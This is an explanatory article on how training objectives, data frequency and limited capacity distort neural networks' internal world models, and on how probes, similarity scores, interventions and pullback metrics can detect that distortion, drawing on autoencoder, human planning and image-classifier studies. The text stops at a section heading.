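# How Training Objectives Distort Learned World Models, and How Interpretability Methods Can Detect It

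## What it means for a training objective to distort a representation

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose a training objective, a quantity that measures how good the outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to improve that quantity over a large set of examples. Common objectives are predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) accurately, reconstructing a compressed image faithfully, and maximizing reward, the points an agent earns for acting well. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called its internal activity. The pattern of activity that an input produces is the network's representation of that input.

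A representation can encode facts about the situation that produced the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera supplies pixels but whose motors need only the robot's position on the floor plan. If the robot's neural network computes that position while turning pixels into motor commands, it has a world model, which is an internal representation of an environment's state, and often of how that state changes, that a system can use to predict or plan. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did much to popularize the term in *World Models*, where they trained one large network to compress and predict an agent's surroundings and a much smaller one to act on the result. Definitions still vary. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, requires a model to capture how the environment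 evolves and how this depends on the agent's actions, whereas Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state.

Every world model leaves out some details, just as a floor plan leaves out the colour of the sofa. This is efficient when the agent doesn't need those details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of that field, treats compression as relative to the task, so a world model should retain the distinctions that the agent's questions require but need not reproduce every physical detail.

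Distortion can be a problem for people who want to read the model from outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that much research on the internals of networks has a safety motive, because researchers hope to detect and control behaviour that tests of outputs alone would miss. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes that people choose an AI's target from among the concepts they find in its world model, with human values as one candidate. That plan would fail if the model never kept the concept they need or represents it too weakly to use, and either may be the case.

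### Distortion needs a reference

A representation is distorted if it differs systematically from a reference description, which the researcher has to specify. This description consists of the variables of interest and a measure of distance between states. For the vacuum cleaner, these might be two floor coordinates and distance in metres.

Take a straight road that runs from 0 to 10, with a junction at 5. A network receives images from a car's camera and has one task, to report whether the car has passed the junction. Suppose that after training a single internal number $z$ carries the car's position $x$ in the form

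$$z = \tanh(x-5),$$

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It is steep around the junction and almost flat near both ends of the road. The reference description is position, with ordinary distance along the road.

The table lists five pairs of positions. The two positions in each pair are 2 units apart on the road. The last column gives the error rate of an observer who must tell from one noisy reading of $z$ which of the two positions produced it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent.

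| Positions | Distance on the road | Distance in $z$ | Wrong answers with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 1.52 | practically none |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 0.96 | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.23 | 12% |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.035 | 43% |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 49% |

Positions 4 and 6 end up about 300 times further apart than positions 0 and 2. Yet without noise nothing has gone missing. The formula $x = 5 + \operatorname{artanh}(z)$, where artanh is the inverse of tanh, returns the exact position from any value of $z$. This is rescaling: the representation keeps all the differences but stretches some and shrinks others. (The local amount of stretch is the magnification factor, a term from neuroscience, where it describes sensory maps in the brain.)

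Noise limits what an observer can recover from $z$. A disturbance of +0.1 shifts the decoded position by 0.1 at the junction, but at position 2 it moves the decoded position from 2 to about 3.55. An observer could still tell 0 from 2 by averaging, but would need around 4,600 independent readings to reduce the error rate to 5 per cent, so in practice the difference is lost.

Merging is distortion in which different states receive the same or nearly the same representation. A network that stored −1 for every position before the junction and +1 for every position past it would merge each half of the road into a point. There is no sharp boundary between merging and rescaling. If the network used a steeper curve, $\tanh(10(x-5))$, positions 0 and 2 would still have different values mathematically, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round both to exactly −1.

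A representation omits a variable when it carries no information about it. The camera images show the colour of the car ahead, but the task never needs it, and $z$ depends only on position. If colour and position are unrelated, no decoder can recover colour from $z$. Even the network with two values does not omit position, because we can still infer from −1 that the car is between 0 and 5.

These verdicts all depend on the reference. If the reference is which side of the junction the car is on, $z$ is close to perfect, and so is the network with two values. Information theory makes the choice of reference explicit with a distortion function, which specifies how heavily each kind of error counts (*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, 2026). If only naming the wrong side counts as an error, one bit is enough to remove all error. If the error is distance along the road, that same bit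 leaves a best guess of 2.5 or 7.5, which misses by 1.25 on average when the car is equally likely to be anywhere.

### Changing the objective and nothing else

Purpose-driven distortion is distortion that changes when the objective changes while the environment, the data, the architecture (the network's wiring plan) and the capacity stay fixed. In the road example, the task causes the flat ends of the curve by assumption, but establishing the cause in a real network requires an experiment. For the road, the experimenter would train the same kind of network on the same images, this time requiring it to report $x$ itself. If 0 and 2 now lie about as far apart as 4 and 6, the original objective caused the compression at the ends, and if the ends are still compressed, something else caused it.

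Frequency in the data is one candidate. Suppose 95 of every 100 training images show the car between 4 and 6. Even a network that must report the exact position reduces its total error most by being accurate between 4 and 6, so it may use most of the range of $z$ for those positions. Barez and colleagues cite work on real language models in which the frequency of words in the training text was the main predictor of the order in which the models learned them.

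Limited capacity can also distort a representation. Capacity is the amount of information a representation can carry. If $z$ could take only four values, many positions would have to share a value under any objective, though the objective could still influence which positions share one. The objective and limited capacity can therefore both contribute to the same distortion, and comparing a small network trained on one task with a large network trained on another would not separate their effects.

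Ease of learning can also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. Telling the two halves of the road apart may be easier than measuring distance, and a network may learn the easier distinction early and continue to represent it strongly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, find that simple features can dominate a network's activity over complex ones that play a similar role in its computation, and that features more common in the data can dominate in a similar way. Such an imbalance could be mistaken for an effect of the objective, even though the objective treats both features alike.

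Vakalis (2026) ran a version of the counterfactual test in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, training a model to predict the next token in sequences governed by a hidden coefficient. The model could in principle have inferred the coefficient from its input, but Vakalis could not read it from any tested part of the trained model's state. Tracking the coefficient would have lowered the total loss (the error that training reduces) by only about 0.3 per cent. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient, and kept the model family, data and number of training steps the same, the coefficient became readable. Vakalis calls the analysis exploratory, and it covers only one artificial environment, but the design is the right one because the information was available in both cases and a change in what training rewarded determined whether the model kept it.

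Other results suggest that the training objective does not always have a large effect. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes a comparison of 25 image networks with identical architecture and training data, each trained on a different visual task. It measures universality, roughly the extent to which different models share the same features, and concludes that the objective may change it slightly in some groups of models. This is evidence against the idea that each task produces an entirely separate world model. It does not show how any one network spaces individual states, which is where the distortion occurs in the road example.

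A coarse objective also doesn't have to yield a coarse representation. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch to predict either the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, or a much smaller set. It reports that very coarse labels were enough to produce representations that resemble human ones. Similarly, a network trained to predict only the side of the junction doesn't need to keep exact position, but it may still do so.

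Any such test has two complications. First, "the same data" is ambiguous, because a new objective usually brings new target answers. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, deals with this by separating the world (a fixed set of cities) from the tasks that generate training examples from it. The test then has to hold fixed the world and how often each part of it comes up. Second, networks start from random weights, and Park found substantial variation between runs on the same task. A difference between two objectives is therefore weak evidence that the objective matters unless it is larger than the difference between two runs with the same objective.

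### What probes, similarity scores and interventions measure

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activity while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activity values. It is deliberately simple because a powerful probe might compute the variable itself from other information in the activity, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even simple probes need a baseline, because probes recover a good deal from networks with random weights, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*.

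Li and colleagues turn this method into a definition. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $r(w)$ the activity it produces by way of the camera, and $\varphi(w)$ the simplified description that interests the researcher, such as position. The network contains a world model of that description if some simple function $g$ satisfies

$$g(r(w)) = \varphi(w)$$

to a good approximation. They add further conditions, among them that an equally simple function must not be able to read the description straight from the input, since the network would then have contributed nothing. The equation constrains what one can recover. It places no constraint on how far apart the network puts two states.

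This gap is wide in the road example. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere on the road and there is no noise, a flexible probe that learns the artanh curve recovers $x$ perfectly, despite a 300-fold difference in spacing. A linear probe explains about 88 per cent of the variance in position. With the noise from the table it still explains 87 per cent, although the noise makes it impossible to tell 0 from 2. For the network that stores only −1 or +1, the figure is 75 per cent. The scores stay high because most of the variation in position is between the two halves of the road, and all three versions of $z$ preserve which half the car is in. So a probe can decode position successfully from a rescaled representation, and can score well on average even when the representation has merged positions. Testing each stretch of road separately would reveal both the merging and the effect of the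 noise.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. A probe may fail to find a variable because the network dropped it or because the probe is too simple for how the network encodes it. Vakalis therefore treats a low score as a failure to decode and does not claim that the information is absent. The researcher also has to think of a variable before probing for it, since, as Park writes, "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

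Similarity scores compare two networks directly, so the researcher does not have to name a variable. The most widely used is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) applied to comparing networks. The researcher shows both networks the same inputs and records, in a table for each network, how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well the two tables agree after subtracting the averages. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables; it runs from 0 to 1. CKA can detect that one part of a representation has been stretched more than another, but rotating the whole representation or enlarging it evenly in all directions does not change the score.

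For representations that consist of one number, linear CKA equals the squared correlation. It is 0.88 between $z$ and a network that stores $x$ itself, and 0.93 between $z$ and the network that stores only the side. This order is right, since $z$ is closer to a side label than to a map of the road. But 0.88 looks like strong agreement, which makes the distortion easy to miss, and a single number cannot show that the disagreement is at the two ends.

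Neither decoding nor similarity shows whether a network uses the information it contains. Belinkov describes experiments on models whose training data gave every example the same value of a linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still recover it. To study use, researchers turn to interventions, in which they change a network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

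In the road example, replacing the value of $z$ for position 4 with the value for position 6 flips the network's report from "before" to "past", while replacing the value for 0 with the value for 2 leaves the report unchanged. Together, these results show which differences the output depends on, which a probe score cannot show. Negative results are harder to interpret in a larger network. Barez and colleagues point out that removing information from one place may leave behaviour intact because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, and that attempts at removal often leave some of the information behind or damage neighbouring information.

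## Limited capacity in corridor images and remembered mazes

A representation with too little capacity for every fact about its input has to lose some of them. Rate-distortion theory, a part of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon, describes the least costly way to do this. The theory trades off two quantities. The rate is the average amount of information that a code carries about its input, in bits or in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The other quantity is the average cost of the errors that remain when someone reconstructs the input from the code. Its technical name is distortion, but "error cost" is less confusing, because a code can keep this cost as low as possible and still change the spacing between states. In symbols,

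$$R(D) = \min I(x;z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D,$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ the code, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $d(x,\hat{x})$ the cost of mistaking $x$ for $\hat{x}$. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much the code reduces uncertainty about the input. $R(D)$ is then the lowest rate that keeps the average error cost at or below $D$. This curve is convex and never rises as $D$ grows, as *Decision, Inference, and Information* explains, so each further cut in error cost takes at least as much extra information as the last one did.

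A one-bit code has only two possible messages to describe the car's position on the road from 0 to 10. The best such code minimizes the mean squared error. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere, the best code cuts the road at 5 and reconstructs the position as 2.5 or 7.5. If the car is in the first half ten times as often as in the second, the best cut moves to 3.25 and the reconstructions become about 1.6 and 4.9. The code then places a car at 9 at about 4.9.

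If all positions are equally likely again but errors in the first half count ten times as heavily, the best code is exactly the same, with its cut at 3.25, because the average multiplies the weight of each error by how often it occurs. Someone who sees only the finished code therefore can't tell whether frequency or importance produced it.

### A network with a limit on information

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that makes this trade-off on data such as images. One half, the encoder, turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers $z$. The other half, the decoder, reconstructs the image from a random draw from that distribution. In the beta version, training minimizes

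$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log p(x|z)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the original pixels a low probability. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ for this image departs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve. If the encoder produced $p(z)$ for every image, the second term would be zero and $z$ would carry no information about the image. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes information about the image in $z$.

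TU Berlin's *Connections to Statistics and Machine Learning*, an online textbook chapter, identifies these terms with the error cost and the rate. The match is not exact, because the KL term is in general only an upper bound on the true rate (Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Rate Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*). A network with a KL term of 10 nats may therefore carry less than 10 nats about its images.

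D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, used such networks to study capacity, frequency and task separately. To control capacity, they replaced the second term with $\gamma\,|D_{\mathrm{KL}} - C|$, where $C$ is a target that rises from zero to a chosen maximum during training. The penalty applies below the target as well as above it, so a network with a high target has to use its capacity. Otherwise, training can end in posterior collapse. *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations* describes the extreme case, in which a powerful decoder works without the code and every input gets the same representation.

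### Two sliding corridors

The data were 200,000 black-and-white images of 13 by 13 pixels. A horizontal white line divides each image into an upper and a lower part. Each part contains a "corridor", a vertical white line with random white pixels around it. The corridor can be at any of 13 positions, from 0 (left) to 12 (right). The two positions vary independently, so the reference description is two numbers. The networks had five numbers in $z$, called channels, which is three more than the positions require.

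D'Amato and colleagues trained each version of the network at capacities of 0.3, 1, 3, 6 and 10 nats (their methods section gives 0.1 as the lowest value). Specifying one of the 169 combinations of positions exactly takes 5.1 nats, so 10 nats is nearly twice the capacity required to encode the two positions. The lowest capacity, 0.3 nats, is less than half of what is required to encode a single yes-or-no answer.

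The baseline network only had to reconstruct images in which all corridor positions were equally common. At 10 nats it used one channel for each of the two corridors, and each channel changed smoothly as its corridor moved. Plotted on a plane, the images formed a square. At 0.3 nats it still used one channel per corridor, but each channel was almost a switch between left and right, so the images gathered near four corners, corresponding to corridor positions (2,2), (2,10), (10,2) and (10,10). D'Amato and colleagues call this prototypization. In the terms used for the road, it is merging, and low capacity produced it without a classification task or imbalanced data.

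Their first experiment changed only how often each image appeared. In one version, images with the lower corridor at positions 0 to 6 appeared ten times as often as the rest. At 10 nats the square changed only slightly, though the network now used four channels, two of them for fine detail. At 0.3 nats the channel for the lower corridor varied only over positions 0 to 6. When given an image with the lower corridor further right, this network reconstructed the corridor at position 3. The same thing happened to the car at 9 in the two-message code. D'Amato and colleagues call this effect specialization, and they suggest that the network can specialize because errors on rare images add little to the total loss.

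In another version, the common images had both corridors at the same position. These images moved further apart from one another, even at 10 nats, while the distances among the rarer images barely changed. At 0.3 nats, the whole arrangement folded up.

The second experiment kept the images and their frequencies fixed and added classifiers, small networks that had to use $z$ to answer a question. Training now minimized the reconstruction error, the capacity penalty and the classification error together.

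| Added task | Code at 10 nats | Code at 0.3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Is the upper corridor left of the lower one, or level with it? | Square remains, turned by 45 degrees, with the two classes further apart | One channel, two clusters |
| Is the upper corridor left of position 6, or are both at 6 or beyond? | Much the same, with unequal areas for the two classes | Much the same |
| Are the corridors aligned? | Four channels, one of which responds only to alignment | Only the alignment channel remains |
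| Which of five bins does each corridor occupy (25 classes)? | All five channels, with sharp steps between bins | 9 classes stay distinct and the other 16 merge |
| All four questions together | A mixture of these patterns | Three clusters, and only two tasks solved |

The 45-degree turn occurs because the difference between the two corridors' positions is enough to determine whether the upper one is left of the lower one. One channel carries this difference, and the second can carry the sum, so that both positions can be recovered from the two channels together. At 0.3 nats, only the difference channel remains.

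D'Amato and colleagues call the growing distance between classes orthogonalization, although in the low-capacity code for the left-or-right question both clusters lie along a single line rather than at right angles. For every pair of images, they divided the distance between the two representations in one network by the distance in another, so a ratio above 1 means that the pair is farther apart in the first network. Adding the left-or-right task gave ratios below 1 on average within a class and above 1 between classes.

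A probe for the two positions would probably have missed this at 10 nats, since both networks keep the positions. CKA would also have missed the rotation, because CKA is unaffected by rotations. Plots of the individual channels revealed it. The distance ratio ignores the noise the encoder adds. Two images can move closer together and remain just as easy to tell apart if the noise shrinks too.

Adding classification tasks made reconstruction worse. At every capacity, the baseline reconstructed images better than any network with a classifier, and the network with all four classifiers did worst. *A Geometric Lens on Physics-Aligned Data Compression* derives a more general version of this tradeoff for scientific data. At a fixed rate, preserving a chosen physical quantity more accurately must worsen ordinary reconstruction whenever the two require accuracy in different directions.

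### Separating frequency from the task

Only the second experiment tests for purpose-driven distortion, because the first changed the data but not the objective. The comparison is clearest at 0.3 nats. Both networks had the same images, architecture and capacity, so the difference in what they kept came from the task. The baseline kept a coarse position for each corridor, while the network with the alignment task kept only whether the corridors were aligned. No decoder could recover from that single channel whether an aligned pair was on the left or the right.

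In these networks, frequency improved the representation of common images at the expense of rare ones, whatever question someone might ask about them. The left-or-right task instead separated images with different answers and brought images with the same answer closer together, even though all positions were equally common.

However, the three names do not correspond exactly to three causes. The network with 25 classes kept 9 of them distinct at 0.3 nats and merged the others, which looks like specialization even though all the images were equally common. D'Amato and colleagues call the two effects analogous. So when a model represents part of its environment in fine detail, that part was not necessarily common in the training data.

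These results come from one artificial dataset, with one training run for each version at each capacity. Small differences, such as four channels instead of two, could therefore be due to chance differences in the starting weights. The separation of classes is more convincing because it appeared with several tasks. The paper also claims that difficult tasks produce more distinct representations of individual images. This is harder to assess because the supporting example compares the 25-class network at 10 nats with networks for easier tasks at 0.3 nats, so both capacity and difficulty differ.

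### The simplified maze in a planner's head

People who plan a route also have limited capacity. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which later appeared in *Nature*, proposed that a planner first chooses a simplified version of the problem and then plans within it. They call this value-guided construal. In their mazes, a construal $c$ is the set of obstacles that the planner bothers to represent. Its value is

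$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|.$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified maze, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step before the goal subtracts one point, and so does each represented obstacle. The formula resembles rate-distortion theory, but it counts obstacles instead of bits and uses the quality of the plan instead of the accuracy of reconstruction.

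Suppose three routes lead from a start to a goal. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, which takes 6 steps, and obstacle B blocks the left-hand route, which takes 8. The right-hand route takes 10 steps and is open. Obstacle C stands right beside it but blocks nothing. The first step scores −1 and, as in the model of Ho and colleagues, each later step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so a plan that gets stuck forever scores −100.

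| Obstacles represented | Plan | Utility in the real maze | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct route, stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | Left-hand route, stuck at B | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Right-hand route | −9.6 | 2 | −11.6 |
| A, B and C | Right-hand route | −9.6 | 3 | −12.6 |

The best construal contains obstacles A and B and omits C. The planner never goes near B, but would choose the wrong route if the construal left it out. C does not affect the plan, however close it is to the path. Ho and colleagues model people as choosing construals imperfectly, with a probability proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{VOR}/0.1)$. A planner in this maze would still choose the construal with A and B about 22,000 times as often as the one with all three obstacles.

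In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the probability the model assigned to an obstacle. Relevant obstacles tend to lie near the route, however, which weakens this support for the model. When Ho and colleagues fitted several explanations together, distance from the path people had taken accounted for more of the ratings than value-guided construal did.

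They therefore designed four more mazes with obstacles like B, which matter for the plan but lie far from the best route. The obstacles vanished once a participant began to move, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to say which was correct. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the model marked as relevant. In the combined analysis of these mazes, the model's relevance predictions contributed more to the fit than any other predictor, including distance and methods of searching through possible routes.

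Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remember what they look at or walk past. They showed new participants the same patterns for the same lengths of time, but these participants were only waiting for a red dot. Another group followed a trail of markers along the original participants' paths, so they made the same moves without planning them. Controlling for both groups' answers reduced the model's coefficient for accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.58, but reduced the one for confidence from 0.104 to 0.039, so looking and moving explain more of the confidence ratings than of the accuracy. In a separate version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people uncovered the relevant ones more often and looked at them for longer.

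The model leaves out how an obstacle's neighbours affect attention to it. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. Participants' awareness of an obstacle rose with their awareness of its nearest neighbours, even after controlling for its relevance under the model. They therefore tended to represent irrelevant obstacles near relevant ones as well. Their representations were closer to the model's predictions when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side of the maze. A real planner might therefore represent obstacle C if A or B stood next to it. What people represent depends on the task and on how easily they can attend to one region of space, much as a network's features can depend on how easy they are to learn.

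### Goals and maps in the brain

Brain recordings are more direct evidence about a representation than awareness or memory. D'Amato and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muhle-Karbe and colleagues, *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex*, as evidence that rewards compress the representation of a maze in both brain regions. The hippocampus is central to memory for places, and the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, helps to evaluate outcomes. This compression is consistent with limited capacity, but the effect of the left-or-right task at 10 nats shows that goals could also compress a map when there is no shortage of capacity.

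Goals do not always distort spatial maps. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from rats that ran through one maze with different sets of goals. Hippocampal activity distinguished the sets of goals along a direction largely at right angles to the directions that encoded space, so the maps for different goals stayed aligned. Similarly, at 10 nats, the corridor network with the alignment task put the answer in a separate channel and left the positions in the others.

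Evidence from single cells is mixed too. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. According to *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, some studies found that these spots move towards goals or cluster around them, while others found no response to goals. The paper suggests that the result depends on conditions such as the demands of the task, how new the goal is and how often the animal repeats the same path. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* adds that goal locations alter the grid-like maps in rodents' brains. Such findings are hard to interpret because an animal usually spends more time near a goal than elsewhere. A map with more detail around the goal could therefore reflect either the goal's importance or how often the animal is there, and the two-message code with its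 cut at 3.25 has the same ambiguity.

### Distortion with capacity to spare

Limited capacity does not fully explain the distortion in the corridor networks, because the tasks still changed the distances between encoded images at 10 nats, when both positions fitted comfortably. The answer to every task follows from the positions, so the network had no additional facts to store. A likely reason is the noise in the encoder's output, which makes images on either side of a class boundary easy to confuse. Moving these images apart reduces the classification error even when the network already encodes both positions.

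Another possible reason is the simplicity of the classifiers. When D'Amato and colleagues froze the baseline network and then trained linear classifiers on its code, the classifiers learned every task except detecting alignment. A linear classifier can't detect alignment from two separate positions, because it can only draw a straight boundary and the aligned images form a line with other images on both sides. Joint training avoided this problem by giving alignment its own channel. But simple classifiers can't be the only cause, since the 25-class task used a more flexible classifier and its code also broke up into separate classes at 10 nats.

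A capacity of 10 nats was ample for the positions but not for the whole image. The random white pixels around the corridors carry roughly 20 nats more, according to the formula that generated them, and recording them would improve reconstruction. A stricter test would remove these pixels or raise the capacity until everything fits, and would repeat each training run. The evidence so far suggests that a task can rescale a representation even when the network has enough capacity for the relevant facts. Too little capacity had a more drastic effect, since at 0.3 nats the alignment task removed the positions almost entirely. Extra capacity does not fix every objective, though, since training a model to predict its own next internal state can fail at every capacity, as the section on world models for control describes.

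Whether limited capacity causes people to leave out irrelevant obstacles remains an open question. In the small maze, if there were no penalty for representing an obstacle, the construals with and without C would have equal value, and the formula would not favor leaving C out. Ho and colleagues thus attribute the omission to limited resources, but they assumed a penalty of one point per obstacle and did not vary it. An experiment could vary it by giving people a second memory task while they plan. If limited capacity causes the omission, people with the second task should forget more of the irrelevant obstacles, and people with very few obstacles to remember should remember nearly all of them.

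## Image classifiers that stretch space near the decision boundary

D'Amato and colleagues detected stretching in their corridor networks by comparing distances between pairs of images. Each distance adds up all the stretching along the path between two images, so it doesn't show where the representation changes fastest. The pullback metric, a tool from differential geometry, measures the stretching at each input separately. It suits classifiers because the obvious place to look for stretching is the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes.

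### Measuring the stretch at one point

Suppose the input $x$ consists of $d$ numbers and the representation $\Phi(x)$ of $n$ numbers. The first step is to change each input number by a tiny amount and record how quickly each number in the representation responds. These rates form a table $J$, the Jacobian. Multiplying $J$ by its own transpose gives the pullback metric $g$:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial \Phi_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad g = J^{\top} J.$$

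A small step $v$ in the input moves the representation by a distance of about $\sqrt{v^{\top} g\, v}$. The magnification factor, $\sqrt{\det g}$, combines all directions into one number. It measures how much the mapping enlarges a tiny area around $x$, or a tiny volume if the input has more than two dimensions.

On the road from 0 to 10, there is one number in and one number out, so the magnification factor is just the slope of the curve:

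$$\sqrt{\det g} = \left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right| = 1-\tanh^2(x-5).$$

The rate at which $z$ changes with position is 1 at the junction, 0.42 one unit away, 0.071 two units away and 0.00018 at either end. Integrating this rate from 4 to 6 gives 1.52, the distance in $z$ between those two positions. The contrast comes entirely from shrinking the rest of the road, since the representation doesn't enlarge the junction.

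With two inputs, the single factor can hide a lot. If the network also stored the car's distance from the kerb at half scale, then

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} (1-\tanh^2(x-5))^2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sqrt{\det g} = \tfrac12\,(1-\tanh^2(x-5)).$$

If the network dropped the distance from the kerb, the factor would be 0 everywhere, even at the junction. A mapping that doubled lengths along the road and halved them across it would have a factor of 1, the same as a mapping with no distortion.

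### Stretching by design

Shun-ichi Amari and Si Wu proposed in 1999 that engineers should stretch space near the boundary on purpose. They worked with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, the support vectors. Such a machine compares inputs through a similarity function $k(x,y)$, the kernel, which implicitly defines a representation. Amari and Wu expected that extra room around the boundary would make the classes easier to separate, but nobody knows where the boundary is before training. Their solution, as *Conformal Transformation of Kernels* (2024) explains, was to fit the machine once to find the support vectors, change the kernel around them, and fit it again. The new kernel is

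$$\tilde k(x,y) = h(x)\,h(y)\,k(x,y), \qquad h(x) = \sum_{v} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-v\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the support vectors $v$, and $\tau$ sets how far the influence of each one reaches.

A common choice for $k$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which magnifies space equally everywhere. In $d$ dimensions, at a distance $r$ from an isolated support vector, the change multiplies that magnification by $e^{-dr^2/2\tau^2}\sqrt{1+\sigma^2r^2/\tau^4}$. In two dimensions with $\sigma=\tau=1$, this factor is 1 at the support vector and 0.041 two units away, so areas near the support vector are now magnified about 24 times as much as areas two units away. *Diversifying Support Vector Machines for Boosting using Kernel Perturbation* (2017) describes the method as raising resolution near the boundary and lowering it elsewhere. The method improved accuracy on some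 small tasks.

### What ordinary training does

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, asked whether neural networks develop this pattern by themselves. (The latest version, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026), keeps the main claims under a new title.)

They first proved that, in an untrained network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random, normally distributed weights, the magnification factor depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A map of it would consist of concentric circles, which have nothing to do with the task unless the task also depends on that distance. So if a wide network's map has a ridge along the decision boundary after training, training created the ridge.

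In one small task, a network had to tell whether a point in a square lies above or below the line $y = \frac{3}{5}\sin(7x-1)$. Before training, the peaks in magnification had no clear relation to the line. After training, the peaks formed a clear ridge close to the line in a network with 250 hidden units, but followed it only roughly in a network with 5. In a network with three hidden layers, the ridge appeared in every layer, and the contrast between high and low magnification grew with depth.

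The space of possible images has too many dimensions to map in full, so Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured magnification along blends of two images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they took a picture of a 7 and mixed in more and more of a 6. In a network with one hidden layer and more than 95 per cent accuracy, magnification rose near the middle of the path, roughly where the network's answer switched from 7 to 6, and stayed lower at the real digits. On a triangle of blends between three digits, magnification was high near the centre, where several boundaries meet.

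They then trained a ResNet-34, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and reached 92 per cent accuracy on test images. Each photograph has 3,072 input numbers, but the last hidden layer has only 512, so $\det g$ is zero and they multiplied only the non-zero stretches. Magnification was again largest near the boundaries between classes after each of the network's four blocks of layers, and the contrast was strongest after the last block. At the example photographs, magnification fell during training, so at least part of the contrast comes from shrinking the interior of each class, as in the road example.

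The ridge also appeared at boundaries that should not exist. On a triangle of blends between three photographs of planes, the network misclassified some of the blends as a ship, and magnification rose near this false boundary. The stretching therefore follows the network's classifications, whether or not they are correct. Someone who found such a ridge in an unfamiliar network could infer that the network draws a distinction there, but would need evidence from outside the network to tell whether the distinction is real.

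No training images lie halfway between a horse and a frog, so when photographs of the two are blended, the decision boundary coincides with a gap in the data, and this gap might cause the stretching. Blends of three frogs are just as artificial, but magnification varied only slightly across a triangle of them that the network classified entirely as frogs. This makes the gap a less likely cause, though the evidence is a single triangle. Ambiguous digits made by a variational autoencoder are more realistic than blends, and a network trained on clean digits had higher magnification at these images, on average, than at clean ones.

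A classifier's output has to change at the decision boundary, so stretching in the output is in some sense necessary for correct answers, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues acknowledge. Stretching in a hidden layer isn't necessary, because later weights can amplify a small difference. They also point to a method by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that stretches the input by the same amount everywhere and still matches fully connected neural networks on some simple image and tabular datasets. A ridge in a hidden layer is therefore only one way to classify well.

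Probes would probably have missed the ridge because they don't measure spacing. CKA on ordinary test images might detect that the classes had moved apart, but few of those images lie close enough to a boundary to show where the change happens.

### Similar ridges without labels

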